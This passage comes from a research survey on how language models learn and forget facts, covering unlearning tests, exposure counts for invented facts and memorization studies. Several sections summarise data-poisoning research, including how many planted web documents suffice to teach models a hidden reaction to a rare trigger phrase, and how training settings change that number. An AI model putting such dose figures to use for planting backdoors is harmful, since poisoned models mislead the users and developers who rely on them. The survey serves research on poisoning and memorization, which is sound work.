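*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a study of methods for erasing facts from trained models, points out that a model that has lost the statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano could still infer it from knowing that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that such inference can happen in training even when no single document gives the answer away. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on about 5,000 statements of the distance and direction between a place called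 only "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did so more often than a baseline across ten fine-tuned models, but not reliably, and the paper found the ability weaker in smaller models. The training text was also unusually dense in clues, whereas an ordinary corpus with one fact removed would contain fewer, scattered among billions of unrelated pages.

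Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, come closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the roughly six million articles of English Wikipedia, then retrained it without particular articles and tested it on facts that a similarity search had found in only one article. For some of these facts, the retrained model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones. Ghosal and colleagues call these inferred facts, which the model could derive from general knowledge or from the most similar remaining article. Some may have been lucky guesses, since a model that only matches surnames to countries will sometimes favor a person's true birthplace. Others may have appeared in a second article in wording that the similarity search missed.

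Later text that filters miss is a known problem for models meant to be trained only on old text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 54 billion tokens from books, court records and parliamentary debates published up to 1913. Scanned books carry modern additions such as library stamps, catalog numbers and publishers' notes, which Luo and colleagues used rules to remove. They report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still printed "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues count this as leakage, and they are probably right, but the answer alone doesn't prove it. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a model with no later text could have inferred his name.

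When a model still gets a removed fact right, the designs differ in which explanations they leave open. The table lists these explanations.

| Design | Other documents imply it | The search missed a passage | Earlier training taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues: train from scratch without documents naming both subject and answer | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Nadkarni and colleagues: resume from a checkpoint, replacing documents that name both | Possible | Possible | Possible |
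| Oji and colleagues: continue in Persian without sentences naming the subject | Only text that never names the subject | Possible, through an unlisted spelling | Possible, and the object of study |
| Ghosal and colleagues: train from scratch without one article | Possible | Possible, in another article | Ruled out |
| Luo and colleagues: train from scratch on text up to a cutoff date | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

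The table omits the broad rule of Nadkarni and colleagues because the facts didn't survive it. This means that what the model had learned before the edited stretch was not enough on its own to give the right answer. When facts survived the narrow rule, the model must therefore have learned them at least partly from pages in that stretch that named one of the two terms. Earlier training may still have brought the model close to the answer, with those pages supplying only the last step.

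An extreme form of removal blocks most of these routes at once. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the name of every person, place and event in the corpus with a placeholder and then training from scratch, so that the model cannot attach any fact to a name. But the same program also replaces the names in each test question. The model has nothing to recall when asked for the capital of a placeholder, so the experimenter cannot learn how it would have handled one missing fact if many others were intact.

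Removing the evidence for a fact may also fail to show why models agree on it, because remaining pages, missed passages and earlier training can all lead a model to the true answer. If two models both still give Canberra as the capital of Australia after the deletion, they may have inferred it separately or trained on the same overlooked page. Invented facts avoid this problem, and experimenters use them to measure how many times a model must see a new fact to learn it.

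## How many exposures a new fact needs

If a corpus never mentions a spice called Arqous, a model can learn its ingredients only from sentences that an experimenter has planted, and the experimenter can count those sentences. Nobody can count exposures to a real fact this way, because a web corpus may state it in hundreds of wordings and several languages, or only imply it.

Researchers can add invented facts to the training data, repeating some more often than others, and plot accuracy against the number of exposures. The shape of this learning curve depends on how the facts are tested. A model may complete a sentence from its training text word for word but fail when a question rewords the fact. Or it may answer the reworded question but fail to combine the fact with another from the same passage.

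### What a single exposure does

Chang and colleagues tested all three abilities in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed pretraining OLMo, an early model in the Allen Institute's Olmo family, from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 invented passages into the original training text, including one about a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Forty of the passages appeared ten times, word for word, 100 training steps apart. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but in a new paraphrase each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps.

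Each passage had 15 test sentences. Five came straight from the passage, five reworded those, and five required combining information from several sentences. After every training step, the researchers recorded the model's log-probability for the final phrase of each test sentence.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and the later gains were about equal to one another. Over ten exposures, the gains exceeded the losses.

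Gains were largest on the exact sentences, smaller on the reworded ones and smallest on those that required combining information. When the passages came as paraphrases, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Verbatim repetition produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrasing on all three kinds of test sentence, but that gain faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two groups of passages had reached similar levels.

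The share of the gain that remained fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since an exposure, so the model lost about as much between the 10th and 100th steps as between the 100th and 1,000th. At the middle checkpoint, the model lost about 25% of the gain on exact sentences with each tenfold increase in steps after verbatim repetition, and 21% after paraphrases. At the last checkpoint, however, the gain on reworded sentences faded equally fast after both kinds of exposure, and the gain on combined information faded faster after paraphrases.

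Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked the model to generate an answer, so their experiment doesn't measure how many exposures it would need to generate a correct one. Some of the test phrases are also easy to guess. One sentence about Zorgon ends in "Mars' inhabitants", and a model might make that phrase more probable just by learning the style of the passages.

### A learning curve for 2,048 invented facts

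Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, plotted accuracy against exposures. To test whether a model that learns a fact in one language can use it in another, they needed facts with a known number of exposures in each language. They used AI models to produce 2,048 facts about invented things such as companies, podcasts and tools. For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, averaging about 20 tokens. For example, one document recommends Arqous, an invented product made from celery stalks, for soups and stews.

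They mixed these documents into ordinary text and trained 360-million-parameter models on it from scratch, each on about 7.2 billion tokens. The program planted documents at random, so the actual number of exposures varied a little. In one typical run, facts with a target of 20 exposures received 20.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and facts with a target of 1,000 received 1,012, with a standard deviation of 32. Each fact had five multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions never appeared in training, and the wrong options were meant to be as plausible as the right one to a model that had not learned the fact. For Arqous, the wrong options were carrot, parsley and spinach stalks.

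With no exposures, the models answered 34% of the questions correctly, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000, at about 96%. Gaber and colleagues describe the curve as roughly logarithmic. For a fact that appears in one language only, the formula they fit is

accuracy = a · log(N + 1) + b,

where N is the number of exposures and a and b are constants. A curve of this form that runs from 34% at zero to 96% at 1,000 would pass through about 61% at 20 exposures, 75% at 100 and 85% at 300. These three figures come from the formula rather than from measurements, but they show how much more the early exposures contribute than the later ones. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a logarithm keeps rising and accuracy has to stop at 100%.

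Each fact has only 200 to 300 documents, so a model that sees a fact 1,000 times must see each document about three to five times, and the last part of the curve mixes paraphrase with verbatim repetition. More exposures also come closer together. Twenty exposures spread over the 4,600 training steps are about 230 steps apart, while a thousand are fewer than five steps apart, so we can't tell from the curve how much of the effect comes from the number of exposures and how much from their spacing.

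A second set of invented facts, about people with common first and last names, gave a much flatter curve. Accuracy started at 60% and leveled off at about 87%, a gain of 27 percentage points compared with 62 for the first set. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the training text already contained information about real people with the same names, or that some questions were poorly made. An invented fact is useful for counting exposures only if a model that has never seen it does badly on it, so experimenters have to check this.

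Gaber and colleagues consider their curve consistent with earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on synthetic text such as artificial biographies. According to Gaber and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found nearly perfect memorization after 1,000 exposures, and five differently worded versions of a fact were enough for a model to recall it in other forms. A model can see each version many times, so the number of versions is separate from the number of exposures. Synthetic text of this kind has a fixed structure, whereas the planted sentences about Arqous vary in form and sit among ordinary web pages. The similar results suggest that the rough figure of 1,000 exposures doesn't depend on using synthetic text.

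### Counting mentions in ordinary text

Other researchers have estimated how often real facts occur in a corpus and compared the counts with what models know. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, found that BLOOM still missed many questions with ten thousand matching documents, which makes learning look far slower than it does in the experiments with invented facts.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. One of them, a 360-million-parameter Llama model, can be compared directly with the small models used by Gaber and colleagues because it closely matches their size and design. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues counted one occurrence of a fact for each sentence that contained both its subject and object, then asked each model to pick the right object from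 a list. The Llama model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 85.4% for facts with more. Based on a formula fit to all their results, its accuracy at 1,000 sentences is about 62%, compared with about 96% at 1,000 exposures for the model trained on invented facts.

Part of the difference probably comes from how Christoph and colleagues count exposures. They count a sentence that names Paris and France even if it doesn't say that Paris is the capital. If only a third of mentions state the fact, as in the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read, 300 exposures to the fact would be recorded as 900, and the model would appear to need three times as many exposures as it does at every point in learning.

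The proportion of mentions that state the fact also differs from fact to fact. If two facts each have 900 mentions, but 800 of the first fact's mentions state it and only 30 of the second's do, the model will probably know the first and not the second. Grouping facts by mentions averages the two, so it flattens the curve as well as stretching it.

Searching by name also produces errors. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia with unique identifiers, so that "Buffalo" the football team and "Buffalo" the city have different labels. For a sample of 1,000 entities, it compares searches by identifier with searches by name, using Google's Gemini to judge the results. At least 97% of the results from the identifier search referred to the right entity. The figure fell to 84% for an exact search on the standard name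 as that search returned more results, and to 27% for a search that included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

Searching for names also misses passages that state a fact in other words, as happened in the removal experiments. Missing these exposures makes learning look faster than it is. Gaber and colleagues suggest that overcounting exposures may explain the slower learning curves in natural text, but they did not test this.

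The planted documents also differ from ordinary text in ways that may help a model learn. A 20-token document about Arqous contains little besides the fact, while a Wikipedia article may state a fact once in a subordinate clause. The questions also differ in difficulty. A model with no exposures to the fact could expect to score about 34% on Gaber and colleagues' four-option questions, and only about 12% on the test that Christoph and colleagues used, according to their formula. Counting errors alone can't explain the gap between the two curves.

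| Study | What counts as one occurrence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | One planted document | Choose among four options | Steep rise to about 300, then leveling off near 1,000 at about 96% |
| Christoph and colleagues | One sentence naming subject and object | Rank a list of answers | 26–33% below 1,024 sentences, 79–89% above |
| Gottesman and colleagues | One passage mentioning subject and answer, in any form | Complete a sentence | 7.4% overall, 66% for pairs that often occur together |

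### Thresholds that differ by language

Some researchers have nonetheless looked for the number of mentions at which a model starts to know a fact. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that name both the subject and the object in the relevant language. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

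For each language, they then looked for the cutoff that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. The best cutoff was 108 documents for English, 12 for Spanish and 3,485 for Arabic. A model surely does not need 290 times as many documents to learn a fact in Arabic as in Spanish. The method picks the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes, which depends heavily on how often the model is right in that language overall. In English, the model answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right about 80% of the time. The 108-document cutoff is right 82% of the time.

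In Arabic, nearly all the rule's mistakes are the 209 facts that the model knows even though each has fewer than 3,485 matching documents. Liu and colleagues attribute many such successes outside English to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. For languages that share the Latin alphabet, the document counts can also be too high, because a document that names France and Paris may be in English, French or another language, and the search counts it for all of them.

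### Why there is no single threshold

Larger models generally learn more from the same text, but studies disagree about which facts benefit. In the experiment with passages about Zorgon and other inventions, a 7-billion-parameter model gained more log-probability per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. Pretraining the same model for longer, from 170 billion tokens to 1.5 trillion, did not increase its gain per exposure. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts but had no consistent advantage on facts with more than 1,024 mentions. Gottesman and colleagues, who trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, found that size helped with facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages and made little difference for rarer ones.

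The tests may explain some of the disagreement. A larger model may assign a rare fact a slightly higher probability, which could be enough to rank it first in a list of candidates but not enough for the model to produce it unprompted. The two studies also cover different ranges of model size, and neither includes a model with more than a billion parameters.

The spacing of exposures matters because models forget. Chang and colleagues extrapolated the decline in gains from an exposure to the point where nothing would remain. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, this point came after roughly 90 to 760 billion further tokens, depending on the kind of exposure and test. They hypothesize that a model can't learn a fact whose exposures are further apart than this, no matter how long it trains. If so, a fact in a corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens would need a minimum of between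 2 and 20 evenly spaced exposures.

This limit is uncertain because the researchers followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure and extrapolated the rest. It also depends on the training settings. When they cut the batch from 2,048 rows of text to 128, each exposure had a larger effect but the model forgot it much sooner, and the estimated limit fell to 2 or 3 billion tokens. Speck and Shepard inserted a single passage and could no longer detect its effect at the end of training, which fits this pattern of fading gains.

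A model can lose a fact even after seeing it many times. Gottesman and colleagues checked their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it sometimes lost facts it had previously answered correctly, including about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. It also learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times. Wording is a possible reason. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using a pronoun or a description. This is a correlation, and facts that writers state by name may be easier to learn for other reasons.

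The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from Gaber and colleagues, who planted exposures in a second language. They estimated how much an exposure in Arabic improves a model's accuracy in English, and the reverse, as a percentage of the gain from an exposure in the same language as the test. Averaged over both directions, this was 0.9% for the 360-million-parameter model and 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Oji and colleagues also found limited transfer from English to Persian, mostly for subjects with many English mentions.

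The researchers then removed every difference between the languages except the tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except for their token numbers, so "celery" had a different number in each. Exposures in one copy were worth nothing in the other. When matching tokens had to share half of their internal representation, the value of an exposure rose to 82.7%. When they shared a fifth, it was only 8.6%. A model can treat a fact stated in different tokens almost as a different fact, so a count of exposures means little unless the reader knows which wordings it includes.

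The number of exposures needed also depends on how the fact is tested. A model that can pick a fact from four options after 100 exposures may need many more before it can state the fact unprompted, and more again before it maintains the fact when a user objects. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted, researchers often use tens of thousands of documents for one claim.

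The same number of exposures can make up very different shares of the training text. Gaber and colleagues planted up to 1,000 exposures per fact in the 7.2 billion tokens used to train their small model, or at most about one for every 7 million tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model also received up to 1,000 exposures per fact, but in about 140 billion tokens. That is at most about one for every 140 million tokens, a share about twenty times smaller.

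## Whether the number of copies or their share of the corpus decides

Suppose that 250 web pages name Ballarat as the capital of Australia. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would contain one of these pages about every 48 million tokens, and a corpus twenty times larger would contain one about every billion. If the number of copies decides what a model learns, models trained on either corpus should be equally likely to answer Ballarat. If the copies' share of the corpus decides, the larger corpus would need 5,000 such pages to have the same effect.

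This question matters for agreement between models because companies train on corpora of very different sizes. If the effect depends on the number of copies, a few hundred careless pages could give small and large models the same error. If it depends on their share of the corpus, those pages would have less effect as the corpus grows.

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, which they call dilution. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model at every corpus size they tried.

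### How Hubble separates copies from corpus size

The Hubble models allow a direct comparison because Wei and colleagues trained eight of them, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and whether the corpus contained planted texts. Every model trained on planted texts therefore has a matched control. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one after shuffling, so both have the same mix of web pages.

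The planted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, court records, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. Wei and colleagues assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so the texts with 256 copies were no easier on average than those with one. The texts with zero copies show how well a model handles similar material it never trained on. To limit the total amount of repeated text, the researchers assigned only about a tenth as many texts to 256 copies as to one copy.

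A program then inserted each copy into one of the 2,048-token rows that make up a training batch. It placed the text at a boundary between two documents and trimmed the row back to its original length without cutting the planted text. No row received more than one copy. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. An average batch contained 17 planted texts in the runs on 100 billion tokens and about three in the runs on 500 billion.

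When Wei and colleagues removed existing copies of these texts from the corpus, they searched for fragments half as long as the text if it had more than 40 tokens, which also catches pages that quote a large part of it. One set of test questions still caused a problem because many of its items share the same first sentence, and the random assignment gave some of these items 16 copies and others none. Models trained on the planted texts scored above 50% on items with no planted copies, while the controls scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that this set was useless for studying dilution.

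### The same copies in a larger corpus

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from a given number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a narrower version of this result, that the advantage on test questions leaked into the training text shrinks as the amount of that text grows, until even 12 repetitions of a question can make no significant difference.

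The proposed explanation is that the model forgets a text between copies. In Hubble's smaller corpus, the copies of a text planted 256 times are about 390 million tokens apart on average. In the larger corpus, they are about two billion tokens apart, so the model has more time to forget.

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison supports only the weaker claim that memorization does not depend on the number of copies alone, because the effect weakened when they planted the same number in a corpus five times as large. To show that it depends on the share, they would also have to plant five times as many copies in the larger corpus and recover the original effect, and they report no such test.

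Model size also matters. The table compares the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a model gives a planted text a higher probability than a similar text with zero copies. A figure of 0.5 means the copies had no detectable effect, and 1 means the model always gives the planted text the higher probability.

| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | MMLU questions, 1B model | MMLU questions, 8B model |
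|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For biographies and book passages, the larger model scores about the same at 16 copies as the smaller model does at 64. The number of layers makes a smaller difference. Among models of about 1 billion parameters, one with 32 layers memorized slightly more than one with 16, and one with 8 layers memorized less.

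In the table, a single copy has almost no effect. The control model, which never trained on any of these texts, scored as high as 0.545 by chance, so a score of 0.54 is little evidence of an effect. On the smaller corpus, however, a single copy raised accuracy on three sets of test questions. Results from so few copies need particular care. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, notes that apparent cases of memorization from one exposure often turn out to be reconstructions of templated or common text.

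### When the copies arrive

Six more 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion tokens, with the planted texts appearing in only one half or one quarter of training. The model given them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary Hubble model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

This is hard to explain by either the number of copies or their share of the corpus alone. The four models with copies in a single quarter received the same texts the same number of times, in the same amount of training text, but the results ranged from no memorization to more than usual.

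Wei and colleagues measured memorization at checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, using Wikipedia passages and sentence pairs with 256 copies. In all four models, memorization rose while the copies were appearing in training, peaked just after the last one, and then declined. Bordt and colleagues saw the same pattern when they confined leaked test questions to one stretch of training. The gap between leaked and unseen questions was widest just after that stretch and narrowed as training continued.

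Developers usually shuffle their text, so copies of a common claim are spread throughout training. The order matters more for a claim with only a few copies, which may fall early in one model's training and late in another's. Two companies could then train on identical pages and get models that give different answers.

### What Hubble's biographies measure

The biographies are the part of Hubble most like planted facts. A program filled in a template with details drawn from YAGO, a database of real people and places. One biography describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, in 1968. Each biography also gives a university, an email address and a long identification code. The program chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit the person's nationality.

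This realism makes a control necessary. Models that never trained on the biographies could often infer a nationality from the name. Models trained on some biographies also gave higher probabilities to biographies they had not seen, because they had learned the template. Neither effect is evidence that a model has learned anything about a particular person.

How well the models did depended heavily on the question. When given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the name. It could pick the identification code from a list of candidates, and write it out when given the text before it, but could not produce it from the name alone. At high numbers of copies, the models could easily choose most details from a list when given only the name and nationality,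 but they chose the right occupation less than half the time. A model can therefore learn some facts from a document and not others, even though it has seen them all equally often.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether paraphrases have the same effect as identical copies. They trained a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, replacing the identical biographies with paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A program checked that each paraphrase kept every detail. When the question supplied all the other details, the larger model chose the right answer 89% of the time after training on paraphrases and 100% of the time after training on identical copies. When the question gave only the name, the larger model did better after training on paraphrases, at least for the most frequently planted biographies. The smaller model could not write out the details after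 training on paraphrases.

Paraphrased test questions had no such benefit. Both models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test used in the removal experiments, scored at chance on the originals. Ten rewordings may therefore affect a model more or less than ten identical copies, depending on the question it has to answer afterward.

Because the people in the biographies do not exist, Hubble measures how well models learn new facts, not whether a planted version can displace a true one. Hubble's sentence pairs come closer to testing a choice between versions. Wei and colleagues planted one of two sentences with the same meaning, and the models began to favor the planted wording after as few as four copies. But the two sentences differ only in wording, and neither contradicts what the model knows.

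### The same number at every size

Souly and colleagues studied the risk that someone could teach a model an unwanted reaction to a rare phrase by putting documents on the web. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the corpus grew with the model. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

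Each setup received 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random, and three runs of each combination made 72 models. The models did not learn the reaction from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250 or 500. By the end of training, all of them scored above 200 for the strength of the reaction, and Souly and colleagues count anything above 50 as a clear success.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, about 22 times less. If the share decided, the largest model would have needed at least 2,000 documents, since 100 were too few for the smallest. It needed no more than 250. This is strong evidence that the share doesn't decide this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that the number of documents needed is exactly constant. The smallest model might have needed 110 and the largest 240, and a test with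 only three doses would not have revealed the difference.

A second set of experiments varied the share more finely, from 0.1% to 5% of the text. Souly and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted documents to teach it a different reaction. Success again depended on how many planted documents the model had trained on, except that it needed more in total when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the reaction, and that packing the documents together results in fewer adjustments.

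They found a similar result in fine-tuning, where they varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of planted ones. The total has little influence because β works through an exponent of an exponent. According to the formula, the model would reach a 50% success rate with about 17 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the precise form means little.

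The number of planted examples needed depends on the training settings. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) sixteenfold cut the number needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20, so the number is near-constant only for a given way of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also found cases in fine-tuning where adding contrasting ordinary examples to a fixed set of altered ones strengthened the planted behavior instead of weakening it.

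### Whether the two results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the doses tested. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents. At 256 copies, the planted texts in Hubble also stand out almost perfectly in both models, even in the larger corpus, as the table above shows. Testing only that dose with that measure would have shown no dilution, because the score cannot go above 1. Corpus size has a visible effect at lower doses, where the model has only partly learned a text. Souly and colleagues tested no dose between 100 documents, which failed everywhere, and 250, which worked everywhere, so they could not have seen a moderate dilution in that range.

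Model size is another possible reason for the difference. Wei and colleagues measured dilution by adding text while keeping the model the same. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, the model grew along with the corpus. If larger models learn from fewer copies, as Hubble indicates, that could offset the greater distance between copies in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar. But this can't be the full explanation, because they also trained their models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of documents still decided the outcome across this fourfold range at a fixed model size, which is nearly as wide as Hubble's fivefold range.

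The studies also differ in the amount of training text per parameter. The models in the study by Souly and colleagues trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Hubble's smaller model trained on roughly 80 to 420, which leaves far more room for forgetting. But Hubble's larger model also showed dilution, and it trained on about 12 to 60 tokens per parameter, a range that mostly overlaps with that of Souly and colleagues.

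What the models had to learn probably matters more. All 250 documents taught the same reaction to the same phrase, and the phrase was so rare that ordinary text contained almost nothing that would train the reaction away. In Hubble, each planted text had its own content, so a model had to retain much more and keep thousands of texts apart. The biographies even shared a template, and a model had to connect each name with its own birthplace and none of the others. Neither study planted both kinds of text in the same models, so this explanation is untested.

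How many copies a model seems to need to learn a text can also depend on the measure. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, gave detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages with four copies than to passages with none. But it did not become detectably better at continuing the passages word for word until there were 16 copies. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model passed a threshold for a striking change in behavior. A graded measure can show a gradual loss that such a pass-or-fail test would miss.

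Damage to a model's general ability follows yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text than a matched control. The loss followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The loss grows smoothly with the share, without a threshold at some number of documents. In each comparison, however, the corrupted model and its control trained on the same number of tokens, so number and share rose together and the formula can't say which of them matters. The constants also changed with model size and with the length of training.

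The studies agree that models forget planted text. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on ordinary text after the last planted document, the reaction weakened slowly. In fine-tuning, 100,000 ordinary examples after the planted ones reduced it almost to nothing. In their main experiments, they spread the planted documents over the whole run, so the model kept seeing new ones until near the end. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens are about one billion tokens apart, closer than 256 copies in Hubble's larger corpus. If the model forgets between copies, a fixed number of copies must eventually become too sparse as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues may not have reached that point, and we cannot tell from their data where it lies.

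Neither study planted a claim that the rest of the corpus contradicts. The text added to a larger corpus is mostly irrelevant to an invented biography or a rare phrase, and it can weaken what the model learned about them only through forgetting. For a false claim about a real subject, the added text includes more evidence for the true version. A corpus twenty times larger would contain roughly twenty times as many pages that name Canberra as the capital, but still only 250 that name Ballarat.

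## When the corpus contradicts itself or the world

Web pages about real subjects often contradict one another. Some name Canberra as the capital of Australia and others name Sydney, so a model trained on them has to divide its probability between a true and a false answer.

One might expect a model to follow the relative frequency of claims in its training data. If 70 pages name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30 name Sydney, the model minimizes its total prediction error on these pages by giving Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%. On this view, a true answer has an advantage only if people write it more often.

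The other expectation is that training favors truth because truth is more regular than error. Correct arithmetic follows one set of rules, and a model that learns them can predict the answers to millions of sums. Careless mistakes follow no rule, so the model would have to memorize each one. The model should therefore give the correct answer more probability than its frequency alone justifies. In most text the true answer is both more frequent and more regular, so only an experiment that controls the frequency can distinguish between the two expectations.

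### Errors that follow the counts

Early evidence for the first expectation came from existing models. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus. For each fact, they counted how many training documents name both the subject and each possible answer. For example, GPT-J answered that Tim Mitchell was born in London, but he was born in Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 training documents and with Detroit in 19.

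In 38% of its failures, GPT-J preferred a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. When Kang and Choi restricted the choice to answers of the right kind, picking the candidate that appears most often with the subject gave the correct answer for about 60% of the facts, which was as good as GPT-J. Larger models did better overall, but they still did worst on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

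These are correlations. A document that names both Tim Mitchell and London may not state that he was born there, so the errors don't show that GPT-J was trained on false statements about his birthplace. They suggest that a model can give a wrong answer that no page states, because the wrong word often appears near the subject.

### Random mistakes and one consistent false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, made true and false answers equally frequent and varied how regular the errors were. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits, so Krestnikov describes training as compression. He argues that training favors whichever system of answers is easiest to compress, and that it favors the true one only when the false answers have no pattern. He has since revised the paper as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model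 Training*, replacing the main measure and withdrawing three of the original claims.

He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a worked solution. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions came in two kinds:

- Random errors: a program inserts a plausible slip into one step. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next problem has a different slip.
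- A coherent falsehood: every problem of one type goes wrong by the same rule. For example, the program always multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5.

A model can predict the second kind of error as easily as the correct answer, because it has to learn only one more rule. If models favor the truth because of its regularity, they should prefer correct solutions in the first corpus and show no preference in the second.

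### Why the usual test flatters the model

Researchers often test such a preference by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher probability. This score works for a coherent falsehood, where each problem has only one wrong solution, but it misleads when the errors take many forms.

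Suppose half of the corpus's solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Its pair accuracy is 100% because the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for truth.

The revised paper therefore compares the correct solution with all the errors that the program could have produced:

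share = P(c) / [P(c) + P(w₁) + P(w₂) + … + P(wₙ)],

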